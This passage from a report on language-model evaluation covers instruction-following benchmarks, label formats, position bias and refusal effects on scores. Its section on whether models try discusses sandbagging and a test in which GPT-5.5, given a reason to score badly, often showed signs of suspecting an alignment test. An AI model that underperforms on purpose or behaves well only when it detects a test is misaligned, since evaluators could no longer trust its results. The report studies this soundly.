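The whole-document tasks had far fewer constraints, yet no model scored above 0.85 on any set of them. "Reply with only the letter" resembles these tasks because it covers everything the model writes, while "End your reply with the letter" covers one line, like the section rules that the best models usually follow. This comparison is suggestive at best, because a one-letter reply is very different from a long document. The whole-document scores are also odd, since the small GPT-5 nano ties with GPT-5.5 on them. The judge adds further error, as its F1 score was 0.73 when Goldstein and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of people, where 1 would mean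 complete agreement.

### ComplexIF

In November 2026, Xu and colleagues released ComplexIF, a benchmark designed to be hard for models that have mastered IFEval. Each task in its program-checked part is a conversation in which a language model simulates a user working on some topic, such as a poem about nature, over four to ten turns. The user states one to three constraints from IFBench during the conversation, and the tested model writes only the last reply, which must satisfy all of them. Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, met every constraint in at least one of eight attempts. After balancing the types of constraint, they had 1,245 tasks.

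Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 14 models tested, met every constraint on 48.4% of the tasks, and the average was 25.1%. On tasks with a single constraint the average was 33.4%, but a second constraint brought it down to 20.5% and a third to 12.5%. The length of the conversation had no detectable effect. Models satisfied constraints from the opening turn as often as those from just before the final reply, so they had evidently not lost track of the earlier instructions.

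Reasoning raised scores considerably. Qwen3.5 27B's score rose from 22.3% to 37.6% when Xu and colleagues turned reasoning on, and GPT-OSS 120B's rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. Reasoning also lengthened the Qwen3.5 models' replies from about 700 tokens to more than 5,000. The ranking of models is hard to interpret because the commercial models ran with reasoning on and nearly all the open-weight models ran with it off.

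A second part of the benchmark has 1,471 tasks with rubrics covering requirements such as tone, audience and persona. Models met 90.6% of the individual requirements, but tasks had 6.8 requirements on average, and the share of tasks on which a model met all of them ranged from 53.0% to 76.5%. Three judge models scored the same replies. A model's score moved by 5 to 9 points depending on the judge, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. A rubric score of 70% therefore means little unless the judge is named, though comparing two models under the same judge can still be informative.

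### What do hard constraints say about a single letter?

Some ComplexIF constraints are much harder than ending a reply with a given letter, so the best model's failure rate of about half doesn't mean it fails such simple instructions that often. One task required the last word of each sentence in a poem to be the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 got two of the three links right and failed because one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light". Another constraint requires a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models failed it in all 369 of their combined attempts.

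These constraints require a model to control the wording of a whole reply while also writing something sensible. Ending a reply with a letter needs no such planning, and models have seen that format many times in training. However, one IFBench rule, which tells the model to choose one of four lettered options without explanation, is close to the rule in a typical test prompt. Xu and colleagues never combined it with other constraints, because it leaves no room for anything else. The valid-reply rate on the test itself is a better measure of how often a model obeys the letter rule than any of these benchmarks.

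ComplexIF is more useful as evidence of how rules combine. Suppose a model follows each of *k* rules with probability *p*, and that breaking one rule has no bearing on the others. The probability that it follows all of them is

$$P(\text{all }k)=p^k$$

A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all the rules in a three-rule prompt 85.7% of the time and all the rules in a six-rule prompt 73.5% of the time. At 99% per rule, the figures are 97.0% and 94.1%.

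ComplexIF makes it possible to check the formula. For tasks with two or three constraints, the table shows the share of individual constraints that a model satisfied, raised to the power of the number of constraints, next to the share of tasks on which the model satisfied all of them.

| Model | Two constraints: predicted | Two: observed | Three constraints: predicted | Three: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
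| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8% | 42.5% | 22.1% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.0% | 27.6% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.4% | 14.4% | 3.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.0% | 9.8% | 1.9% | 4.2% |

Every model does better than the formula predicts. Xu and colleagues report an average difference of 3 points for two constraints and 6 for three. Their explanation is that some tasks make all of their constraints hard to meet, so failures cluster in those tasks and more of the other tasks have none.

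For a test prompt, *pᵏ* is therefore a pessimistic estimate. The upper limit is *p*, since a model can't follow all the rules more often than it follows any one of them. If a prompt has six rules and the model follows each 95% of the time, it should get a fully compliant reply between 73.5% and 95% of the time. A model that rarely breaks any single rule can still lose several points on a prompt with many rules.

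### Format failures in ordinary tests

The IOL-AI challenge, which closed to entries in July 2026, tested models on the problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, *The IOL-AI Challenge*, 2026). In the Olympiad, secondary-school students work out the rules of an unfamiliar language from a few examples. The prompt told the model to answer every item in order under the heading "Answer:", either as a JSON list or with one answer per line, without numbering or markdown, and then to explain its analysis. The scoring program compared answers with the solutions by position, so if a model left out one line, every later answer could be marked wrong.

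Sánchez and colleagues scored the raw replies, then scored them again after a program had removed item labels and split up lists written on a single line. The score combines exact match with a measure of how many short character sequences an answer shares with the solution.

| Model | Score before clean-up | Score after clean-up |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.0 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 49.6 | 56.4 |
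| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.5 | 45.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9 | 41.0 |

The clean-up changed the models' ranking as well as their scores. GPT-5.6 Sol fell behind Gemini 3.6 Flash, and GLM-5.2 overtook DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Counting lines alone would have missed much of this. Claude Opus gave the right number of lines on 13 of the 14 tasks even before the clean-up, yet the clean-up raised its average exact-match score by fifteen points. Fixing the one remaining task could have raised that average by only seven or eight points, so the program must also have repaired replies that had the right number of lines but contained something extra.

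Members of the Olympiad's jury then graded some of the replies by hand and gave Claude Opus 79.5 points out of 100, enough for a gold medal. That is much closer to the score after the clean-up than to the one before it, which suggests that the first score understated what the model could do. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the jury also gave marks for explanations.

The challenge also had a competition for small systems, which had to run on one modest graphics processor within 30 minutes. The leading entrants used prompts that asked only for answers, and focused on the programs that read the replies. Thirty-three teams tried written reasoning, but none of the top six kept it. Among the 25 teams that submitted runs both with and without reasoning, those with it scored 1.55 points lower on average. The extra text made answers harder to extract and used up time, so this result does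 not show that reasoning made the models worse at linguistics.

Models can also fail to follow a format because it is unfamiliar. In *FIREBENCH* (March 2026), Zhang, Bei and colleagues tested 11 models on 2,470 tasks typical of business software, where another program has to read the reply. No model scored above 75% overall. On output format alone, scores ranged from 39.9% to 86.9%.

Models often learn in training to put a final answer inside `\boxed{}`, a command from mathematical typesetting. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct both did this correctly every time. When the prompt asked for `\boxed[]` instead, GPT-4.1 complied 53% of the time and Qwen3 73%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models memorize particular formats rather than learning to follow whatever format they are given. The square brackets were a deliberate trap that no sensible evaluator would choose. Still, perfect compliance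 with one answer format is weak evidence of compliance with another, even when the two look almost the same.

Reasoning helped in ComplexIF, but all three models that Zhang and colleagues tested with and without it followed formats less often when they reasoned. The drops ranged from slight to large, with Qwen3 235B falling from 65.6% to 39.9%. Reasoning did help the same models sort tables, and GPT-5.1 rose from 16.0% to 93.0%. This is probably because reasoning helps when a rule takes work to satisfy, such as linking sentences or ranking rows, and does little when a rule only requires an unusual bracket.

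### Does the wording matter?

An evaluator usually writes one version of an instruction and assumes that any reasonable version would produce the same score. Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023), in *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, tested this assumption on early instruction-tuned models. They collected 319 new instructions written by graduate students in the field and compared them with instructions from the models' training data that asked for the same thing.

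Sun and colleagues report that models lost over five points on average on the unfamiliar wordings, although the overall losses they list for five individual models range from 2.2 to 5.6 points. Losses depended heavily on the task. On MMLU, only one of the five models lost more than a point, probably because the students' instructions for ordinary multiple-choice questions closely resembled those in the training data. On tasks that involved sorting texts into one of several categories, the two Alpaca models lost 14 and 16 points.

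In their tests on seven datasets, Flan-T5 with 11 billion parameters did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task. This fits the earlier finding by Webson and colleagues that models may do a familiar task instead of the one in the prompt. Larger versions of Flan-T5, at least up to 11 billion parameters, were no less sensitive to wording than smaller ones.

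Dong and colleagues tested 46 newer models with IFEval++, which adds nine variants of each of IFEval's 541 prompts. Three rephrase the request, three add a constraint that the scoring program does not check, and three change a detail, such as "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Their main measure, reliable@10, counts a prompt as passed only if the model succeeds on the original and all nine variants. GPT-5 scored 95.9% on the original prompts but 78.4% on reliable@10. The largest relative drop was 61.8%, for the very small Qwen3-0.6B.

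These drops look worse than they are because passing ten variants is harder than passing one, just as meeting three constraints is harder than meeting one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each variant and its failures were independent, it would pass all ten only 65.8% of the time, less than its actual 78.4%. The fall from 95.9% to 78.4% shows that GPT-5 passes some variants of a request and fails others, so a user who phrases a request differently may get a different result. It does not show that the variants were harder than the originals.

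Rephrasing a prompt reduced reliability less than adding a constraint did. GPT-5 succeeded on the original and all three rephrased versions in 90.4% of cases, compared with 86.5% for the versions with an added constraint. Rewording an instruction without changing the task will therefore probably have a smaller effect than the headline figure suggests.

Some sensitivity to wording may also come from the scoring program. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve wordings. With log-probability scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across the wordings, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When the model wrote out its answers and another model judged them, the standard deviation was about half a point. The rankings of four open-weight models also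 became much more stable, with the average correlation between wordings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

This comparison can't show how much each of two changes contributed to the improvement, because the program both stops comparing the probabilities of options and starts reading what the model writes. A judge model isn't always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the existing program recognized equivalent ways of writing an expression, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's.

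A steady average can also hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people grade a sample of replies, and on 27% of the questions, at least one of the twelve wordings changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, this happened on 48%. Gains and losses on different questions mostly cancel out over a whole benchmark, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one question.

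Hua and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Dong and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. A lenient judge can recognize the right answer in an unexpected form, which removes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording in a knowledge test. It can't help in IFEval++, which tests the form of the reply. Rewording a prompt seems to change how a recent model answers more than whether it is right, but a strict scoring program can't distinguish the two.

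### Does the model try?

A test prompt can go unanswered even when the model could understand it. The DeepLearning.AI article *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a large-scale example. Separate programs screened each prompt sent to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI engineering, and blocked flagged prompts before they reached the model. Evaluators could then either record a refusal or have the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answer.

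The choice hardly changed broad averages but greatly changed science scores. Vals AI, an independent tester, reported both versions. On its overall index, Claude Fable 5 scored 75.14% with the substitute's answers and 74.92% with refusals counted as failures. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 93.18% (second place) with the substitute's answers and 55.56% (94th place) with refusals counted as failures.

Neither GPQA score measures Claude Fable 5's knowledge of science. The 37.6-point difference between them consists of correct answers by Claude Opus 4.8, so the screening must have blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. It can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Claude Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly itself. Its accuracy on the questions that reached it was therefore between 89% and 100%. That range describes only the questions the screening let through, which may have been easier or harder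 than the rest.

Artificial Analysis instead included the substitute's answers in its scores, which affected about 8% of the tasks in its main index. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported separate results for tasks that Claude Fable 5 had completed alone. The right choice depends on what the score is for. Customers who send chemistry questions to the model will get the refusals, so a score meant for them should count those refusals. A researcher who wants to know what the model is capable of needs to exclude them.

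Refusals are visible in the results, but a model that deliberately gave wrong answers (sandbagging) would look the same as one that didn't know the right answers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists both refusals and sandbagging among the threats to a valid score. It also reports a test of GPT-5.5 in which Apollo, an outside evaluator, gave the model a reason to do badly by letting it know that a high score might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release.

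GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third, which is good evidence against sandbagging in this set-up. But Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. A model might behave well because it recognizes such a test, so the result is less reassuring than the scores alone suggest. Apollo found no such signs in comparison runs without the incentive, which ordinary test questions also lack.

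## What does a test measure when the model may reply only with an option's index?

An index-only reply is just the letter or number of the chosen option, such as "B" for the kidney question. Evaluators like this format because the model writes a token or two instead of several hundred, and a program can score the reply by exact match, without a second model.

Having the model answer with a letter also solved some problems with the older method, which hid the options and scored the text of each one. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, point out that with four options the older method takes four passes through the model, or eight if the evaluator also corrects for how common each text is, while a letter takes one. The older method's scores also depend on how likely the wording is, not only on how likely the answer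 is. If a question asks which of four quotations comes from *Macbeth*, the right one may get a low probability because few people write like Shakespeare.

But besides knowledge of anatomy, a model needs to match the kidney to the letter "B", avoid favoring any letter or list position regardless of the option there, and write nothing else. It usually has to do this without written reasoning, a separate handicap that the next section covers.

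### Connecting an answer with its label

Robinson and colleagues named the first of these skills symbol binding and showed that GPT-3 was poor at it. They gave it a question with the options pizza, lollipop and French beans, and its most probable answer was "A", for pizza. When they put French beans first and pizza last, its most probable answer was still "A", which now stood for French beans.

To measure binding, they asked each question with the options in every possible order (24 orders for four options) and calculated the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent option. A model that always answers "A" gets 25%, because each option comes first in a quarter of the orders. A model that always chooses the same wrong option gets 100%, so the measure doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. On 100 science questions, GPT-2 scored close to 25%, and GPT-3 scored about half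 as high as Codex and the largest InstructGPT, two models OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further.

Binding made a large difference to accuracy. The table shows scores on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, with five worked examples in the prompt. The middle column gives the best score from three ways of comparing the probabilities of the option texts.

| Model | Scored by option text | Scored by letter |
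|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

GPT-3 scored much lower on science questions when judged by letters than when judged by answer texts. The other two models scored higher with letters, though binding isn't the only reason. A lettered prompt also shows the model all the options, which helps in ways a later section covers.

Newer models still do badly with letters on some tasks. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families without examples, scoring them once by option letters and once by option texts. On MMLU, letters gave an average of 63.6% and texts 40.1%. On HellaSwag, where the options are possible endings to a passage, letters gave 34.4%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and texts gave 70.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest that picking a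 letter is unnatural when the task is to continue a text. Both methods compared probabilities, so badly formatted replies can't explain the low HellaSwag score.

There is some evidence that choosing an option and finding its letter are separate steps inside a model. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. To distinguish an option's position from its letter, they reassigned the letters while leaving the option texts in place, so that the second option might be labelled "D". Right after the last option, a probe could identify the winning option's position in the list. A probe for the letter did well only later, shortly before the model writes its answer. If the steps are separate, a model can choose the kidney but write the wrong letter, and it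 will be scored as if it did not know the anatomy.

### Preferred letters and places

A model may also favor a particular letter, or whichever option comes first or last. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran MMLU four times, each time keeping the correct option in one position for every question. When models answered directly and saw no examples, scores for the best and worst positions differed by 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 15.3 for the small Qwen3-1.7B.

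Worked examples sometimes widened the gap. With five examples, the gap for Qwen3-1.7B grew to 56.9 points, perhaps because the correct letters in the examples were unevenly distributed. Asking the model to reason reduced the gap for most models in English, and models trained to reason at length had almost none. Results were less predictable in other languages. In Chinese, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even when the prompt asked for reasoning.

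Benchmarks usually spread their correct answers over all the letters, so a preference for one letter affects *which* questions a model gets right more than how many. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, measured this effect on individual questions. They told four models to "Respond with only the letter" and asked each question once in each rotation of the options (ABCD, then DABC, and so on). The flip rate is the share of questions on which a model did not choose the same content, such as "kidney", in every rotation.

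| Model | MMLU accuracy | MMLU flip rate | ARC-Challenge accuracy | ARC-Challenge flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.47% | 22.54% | 94.54% | 8.36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.84% | 20.26% | 95.82% | 6.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.30% | 31.23% | 89.42% | 14.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.12% | 54.74% | 77.22% | 29.95% |

When the options were reordered, Llama-3.1-8B kept to the same option on only about 45% of the MMLU questions, but it got 59% right in the original order. At least 14 points of its score therefore came from questions where another order would have changed its answer. Random variation between runs explains little of this. When Hanna and Feng asked the model 100 of the questions four times each, with the options in the same order, it gave the same answer every time on 90.

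As with reworded prompts, the total score is much steadier than the individual answers. A majority vote over the four rotations raised Llama's MMLU score by less than three points and GPT-4.1 mini's by 0.3.

The size of such a bias is hard to sum up in one number, as Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show. They also rotated the options, and then looked at how unevenly a model's answers fell on the letters. If a model chooses the kidney in every rotation, its four answers fall once on each letter, so that question can't make the totals uneven. Only questions with changing answers can. Let *f* be the share of all answers that fall on each letter, and *g* the same share among the questions with changing answers. The standard deviations across letters then obey an exact identity:

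$$\text{SD}(f)=\text{flip rate}\times\text{SD}(g)$$

Suppose one model changes its answer on 20% of questions when the options are reordered, and on those it answers "A" 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. A second model changes its answer on 40% of questions, and on those it answers "A" 32.5% of the time and each other letter 22.5%. Both get a bias score of about 1.7 percentage points, although reordering affects the second model on twice as many questions.

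Ok and colleagues tested 41 open-weight models on twelve benchmarks and found that the flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95). Some of this relation is arithmetic, because a model that changes its answer must be wrong at least once, but it also held where this limit had no effect. Answers changed mostly on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. Order effects are therefore worst for weak models and hard questions, where the model is already unsure.

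Stable answers aren't necessarily correct. Combining each option order with its reverse removed about a third of the changing answers, but some of those were then the same wrong option every time.

### Writing only the label

Lim and Lim (2025) found in *The Atomic Instruction Gap* that many open models failed the remaining requirement, to write the label and nothing else, though it sounds like the easiest. They tested 20 instruction-tuned models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen 2.5, Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and OLMo-2 families. The questions came from MMLU and from MMLU-Pro, a harder version with up to ten options. A typical prompt told the model to choose from A, B, C and D and to "Respond with only the letter", followed by a question, four lettered options and the word "Answer:". One question asked which part of the body collects urine, with the bladder as option A.

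Other versions kept the same questions and options but labelled the options 1, 2, 3, 4 or I, II, III, IV and asked for only the number or numeral. Lim and Lim scored the replies by exact match, so "A. Bladder" received no credit. The models always chose the most probable next token, which removes randomness from the replies.

Lim and Lim ran four experiments. The first used the prompt above. The second left out the instruction but kept the question and options. The third kept the instruction but deleted the text of the options, leaving only four labels, so a model that followed the instruction could only guess. The fourth put three solved examples before the question. The second and third experiments covered 17 of the models, excluding the three largest.

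| | Numerals | Letters | Roman numerals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 63.06% | 42.16% | 32.62% |
| Models worse than guessing on MMLU | 0 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| MMLU-Pro accuracy | 35.50% | 22.33% | 20.17% |
| Valid labels on MMLU-Pro | 98.81% | 51.22% | 44.12% |
| Change in MMLU accuracy without the instruction | −1.87 | −5.71 | −10.84 |
| MMLU accuracy with empty options (guessing: 25%) | 23.34% | 13.90% | 12.97% |
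| Change in MMLU-Pro accuracy with three examples | −0.21 | +3.14 | +3.32 |
| Valid labels on MMLU-Pro with three examples | 99.38% | 58.17% | 56.14% |

On average, changing the labels from numerals to letters lowered MMLU scores by 21 points, and changing them to Roman numerals lowered scores by 30. Few competing models differ by that much. At least on MMLU-Pro, most of the loss came from replies that were not permitted labels. As the fourth row shows, nearly every reply to the numeral prompt was a permitted label, compared with only about half of the replies to the letter prompt.

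The averages hide large differences between models. Qwen 2.5 32B scored 79.91% on MMLU with letters, 79.57% with numerals and 78.72% with Roman numerals, so the choice of label barely affected its score. Llama 3.1 70B scored 47.48% with letters, 80.60% with numerals and 8.40% with Roman numerals. Phi-3 14B scored 63.56% with numerals and zero with the other two.

Larger models did not reliably do better either. On MMLU-Pro with letters, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 by 31.65% to 25.28%, because 90% of its replies were valid and only 32% of the larger model's were. With numerals, the larger model won by 53.09% to 32.53%. An evaluator who used only letters would have concluded that the small model knew more. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), which compares models with human survey respondents, reports that tuned models rarely gave invalid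 replies when told to answer with an option's number, but that the largest one, also a 70-billion-parameter Llama, gave the most.

Three examples greatly helped a few of the models that Lim and Lim tested, but not all of them. Lim and Lim found no statistically significant difference overall, but their test compared ranks across all 20 models. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of valid letters on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 79%, and accuracy rose by 27 points. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the share of valid letters rose only from 7% to 10%.

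The experiment with empty options is harder to interpret. Lim and Lim take the low scores as evidence that models can't carry out the instruction, but a model also scores zero if it points out that all four options are blank, which is a reasonable reply and arguably more useful than guessing.

A few figures for single models must also be wrong, since under exact match a reply can't be correct unless it is valid. Llama 3.3 70B reportedly got 53.09% right on MMLU-Pro with Roman numerals, although only 16.50% of its replies were valid. The MMLU-Pro average for Roman numerals should therefore be at least 1.8 points lower.

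The study has other limits. Lim and Lim compressed all the models to 4-bit precision, which saves memory but can change how a model behaves. They tested the 70B-class models on only 5% of the questions. For MMLU-Pro, that is about 600 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about four points. They included no proprietary models, and all the models they tested are old as of late 2026.

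### One model with three scores

Llama 3.1 70B shows how hard it is to recover knowledge from replies like these. Its results on MMLU-Pro were:

| | Letters | Numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Valid replies | 32.15% | 100% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 25.28% | 53.09% |
| Accuracy among valid replies | about 79% | 53.09% |

The 79% is 25.28 divided by 32.15. It is approximate because Lim and Lim average accuracy over subjects.

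If the numeral run fairly measures what the model can do without written reasoning, both ways of scoring the letter run are far off. Counting invalid replies as wrong gives 25%, which is 28 points too low, and leaving them out gives 79%, which is 26 points too high.

The first error is easy to understand, because some of the invalid replies must have had the right content. The second comes from selection. The valid replies were not a random third of the questions but mostly questions the model could answer. Suppose it would have chosen the same options in both runs. It would then be right on 53.09% of the questions, and it wrote a valid, correct letter on 25.28%. It would be wrong on 46.91%, and it wrote a valid, wrong letter on 32.15 − 25.28 = 6.87%. The share of valid letters in each group would be

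$$\text{right answers: }\frac{25.28}{53.09}\approx 48\%\qquad\text{wrong answers: }\frac{6.87}{46.91}\approx 15\%$$

The model would have followed the letter rule about three times as often when it had the right answer as when it did not.

A test's score can misstate a model's accuracy even if knowing an answer does not help the model format it. Suppose a test has 300 recall questions, of which a model gets 80% right, and 300 calculation questions, of which it gets 30% right. Its true accuracy is 55%. The model usually answers recall questions with a letter, but on calculations it tends to write a number or start working. It gives valid letters on 200 recall questions and 20 calculations. If its accuracy on each type is unchanged among these replies, 166 are correct. The score is then 28% over all 600 questions and 75% over the 220 valid replies, and neither is near 55%. We would need a breakdown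 by subject to establish whether something like this happened in MMLU-Pro, which mixes subjects such as history and physics.

The same pattern appears in Lim and Lim's results. Apart from the two Phi-3 models, which produced almost no valid letters, 17 of the other 18 models were more accurate among their valid letter replies than with numerals. The exception was OLMo-2 1B, where 99.9% of the letter replies were valid, so excluding the invalid ones could barely change its accuracy.

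The runs with three examples allow a further check. If selection inflates accuracy among valid replies, the inflation should shrink as more replies become valid. The three Llama models whose valid replies increased most behave in this way:

| Model | Valid letters, no examples | Accuracy among them | Valid letters, three examples | Accuracy among them | Accuracy with numerals, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
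| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 56% | 79% | 44% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 79% | 68% | 60% | 53% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 93% | 71% | 59% | 52% |

The examples got Llama 3.3 70B to write letters on many questions where its answer was wrong or where it had previously been right in another form. This brought its accuracy among valid replies closer to its score with numerals, but the examples presumably didn't make it worse at answering questions.

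*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tests whether models follow misleading hints. It excludes invalid replies from one of its measures because a refusal is neither a correct answer nor a case of following the hint. That is a sensible definition, but the exclusion can still bias the result through selection. If a model refuses mainly when it detects a conflict between the hint and its own answer, the remaining replies will overstate how often it follows misleading hints.

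### Is this a failure of the models or of the test?

Lim and Lim conclude, with good reason, that instruction-tuned models fail at simple, self-contained instructions. The instruction is short and unambiguous, a person would have no trouble with it, and software that expects a letter may break if it gets anything else. Instruction training also helped less than one might hope. When Lim and Lim compared five tuned models with their base versions, with and without examples, training raised average accuracy in nine of ten comparisons but reduced the spread between label types in only five.

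The invalid replies also support this reading, up to a point, because many models wrote a numeral when the prompt asked for a letter. Only 7% of Qwen 2.5 3B's replies to the letter prompt were valid letters, but 97% were either a letter or a numeral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 15% and 91%. Counting numerals would raise the average share of usable replies across all 20 models from 51% to about 78%, so more than half of the invalid replies were bare numerals. These models still broke the rule, since the prompt listed the letters they could choose from.

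But the numerals also show that the accuracy score is a poor measure of knowledge. If a question has four lettered options and the model replies "2", a person will probably read that as the second option, B. Exact match scores the reply as if the model had chosen the wrong organ. Lim and Lim do not report how many of the numerals pointed to the correct option, so readers can't tell how much of the lost accuracy would return if those replies were counted. Some of the numerals may not have been labels, because "4" could be the answer to a calculation question.

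The best evidence that the labels did not change what most models knew comes from the models that complied. On MMLU-Pro, five models gave valid replies at least 88% of the time with both letters and numerals, and had between one and ten billion parameters or more than thirty:

| Model | MMLU, letters | MMLU, numerals | MMLU-Pro, letters | MMLU-Pro, numerals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.70% | 44.65% | 19.56% | 19.06% |
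| OLMo-2 1B | 37.85% | 38.28% | 12.29% | 14.37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.92% | 57.72% | 31.65% | 32.53% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.91% | 79.57% | 55.81% | 54.12% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 71.12% | 72.28% | 43.69% | 44.87% |

Models that follow the letter rule score about the same with letters as with numerals. The exception is Qwen 2.5 14B on MMLU-Pro, which complied equally often with both but scored nearly four points higher with letters. No other difference among these models is much above two points. The large losses are in models that break the rule, which suggests that the scoring measured whether they followed the format rather than what they knew.

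The score isn't a clean test of format either, because a model that writes the wrong letter has followed the instruction and still gets no credit. The share of valid labels is a much better measure of whether models follow the rule, and it supports a narrower conclusion than Lim and Lim's. Nearly all the models obeyed "Respond with only the number", so they can follow a simple instruction of this kind, but many couldn't follow it equally well for every kind of label.

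Even with letters, how often a model gives a valid reply depends on the set-up. Hanna and Feng's prompt ended with the same words, "Respond with only the letter", and Llama-3.1-8B gave a scorable reply to 1,139 of 1,140 MMLU questions. It scored 59.12%, while Lim and Lim's version of the model scored 29.10% on MMLU with letters and 65.38% with numerals. The two studies used different numerical precision, surrounding text and scoring programs, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

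*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) similarly reports many invalid answers in its first experiment. The number varied with the design of the prompt, and the researchers greatly reduced it after investigating the cause. In the April 2026 version of their own paper, Lim and Lim add that tokenization (how a model splits text) and decoding (how a program picks the model's next token) may explain some of the sensitivity to labels.

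Hanna and Feng's results suggest that invalid letters are a smaller problem for newer models, though not a negligible one. GPT-4.1 mini, like Llama, failed to give a scorable reply to only one MMLU question. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 35, about 3% of the questions. Its accuracy was 84.47% with those counted as wrong and 87.15% with them left out. That 2.68-point difference is as large as its lead over GPT-4.1 mini when both models' unscorable replies count as wrong.

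## Does a required format make a model worse at the task itself?

A model can follow a format rule perfectly and still score lower because of it. "Reply with only the letter" stops the model from writing out the reasoning that some questions need. "Reply in JSON" allows reasoning but forces it into a fixed structure. Under either rule, the model can get a question wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The scoring program can still read the wrong answer, so the problem doesn't show up in the valid-reply rate.

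### Why written steps can change an answer

A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so writing out steps gives it more computation before it answers. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who works 45 hours in a week, earning $10 an hour for the first 40 hours and 1.2 times as much for overtime. A model that has to answer at once must produce her pay, "460", from the question alone. A model that reasons first can write that there are 5 overtime hours, that each pays $12, and that they come to $60. It can then use these results to predict later tokens, so the last step is only to add the $60 to her regular pay of $400.

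If *x* is the prompt, *r* the written steps and *a* the answer, the two ways of replying are

$$\text{direct: } a\sim p(a\mid x)\qquad\text{with steps: } r\sim p(r\mid x),\;\; a\sim p(a\mid x,r)$$

where ~ means that the model samples from the distribution. Good steps make the right answer more probable, and a mistake in them can make it less probable.

A reasoning model writes *r* in a separate thinking phase before its visible reply. The format rule applies only to the reply, so the model can reason for thousands of tokens and then answer "B". An index-only rule prevents reasoning only if the model has no thinking phase or the evaluator has turned it off.

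### Direct answers and written reasoning

How much written reasoning helps depends on the task. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *To CoT or Not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects through a series of moves), 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with reasoning and 56.1 without.

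They also ran their own tests with 14 models on 20 datasets. On MMLU, direct answers were almost as accurate as reasoned ones, unless the question or the model's output contained an equals sign. These questions accounted for up to 95% of the total gain from reasoning. The sorting is rough, because the same question can fall into either group depending on what the model writes. But the result fits another of their experiments, in which models first wrote a plan for solving a problem, such as a short Python program. Answering directly from the plan usually captured only a small part of the benefit, and models had to work through the plan step by step to get the rest. Steps seem to help mainly by keeping track of intermediate results, and the kidney question has no intermediate results to track.

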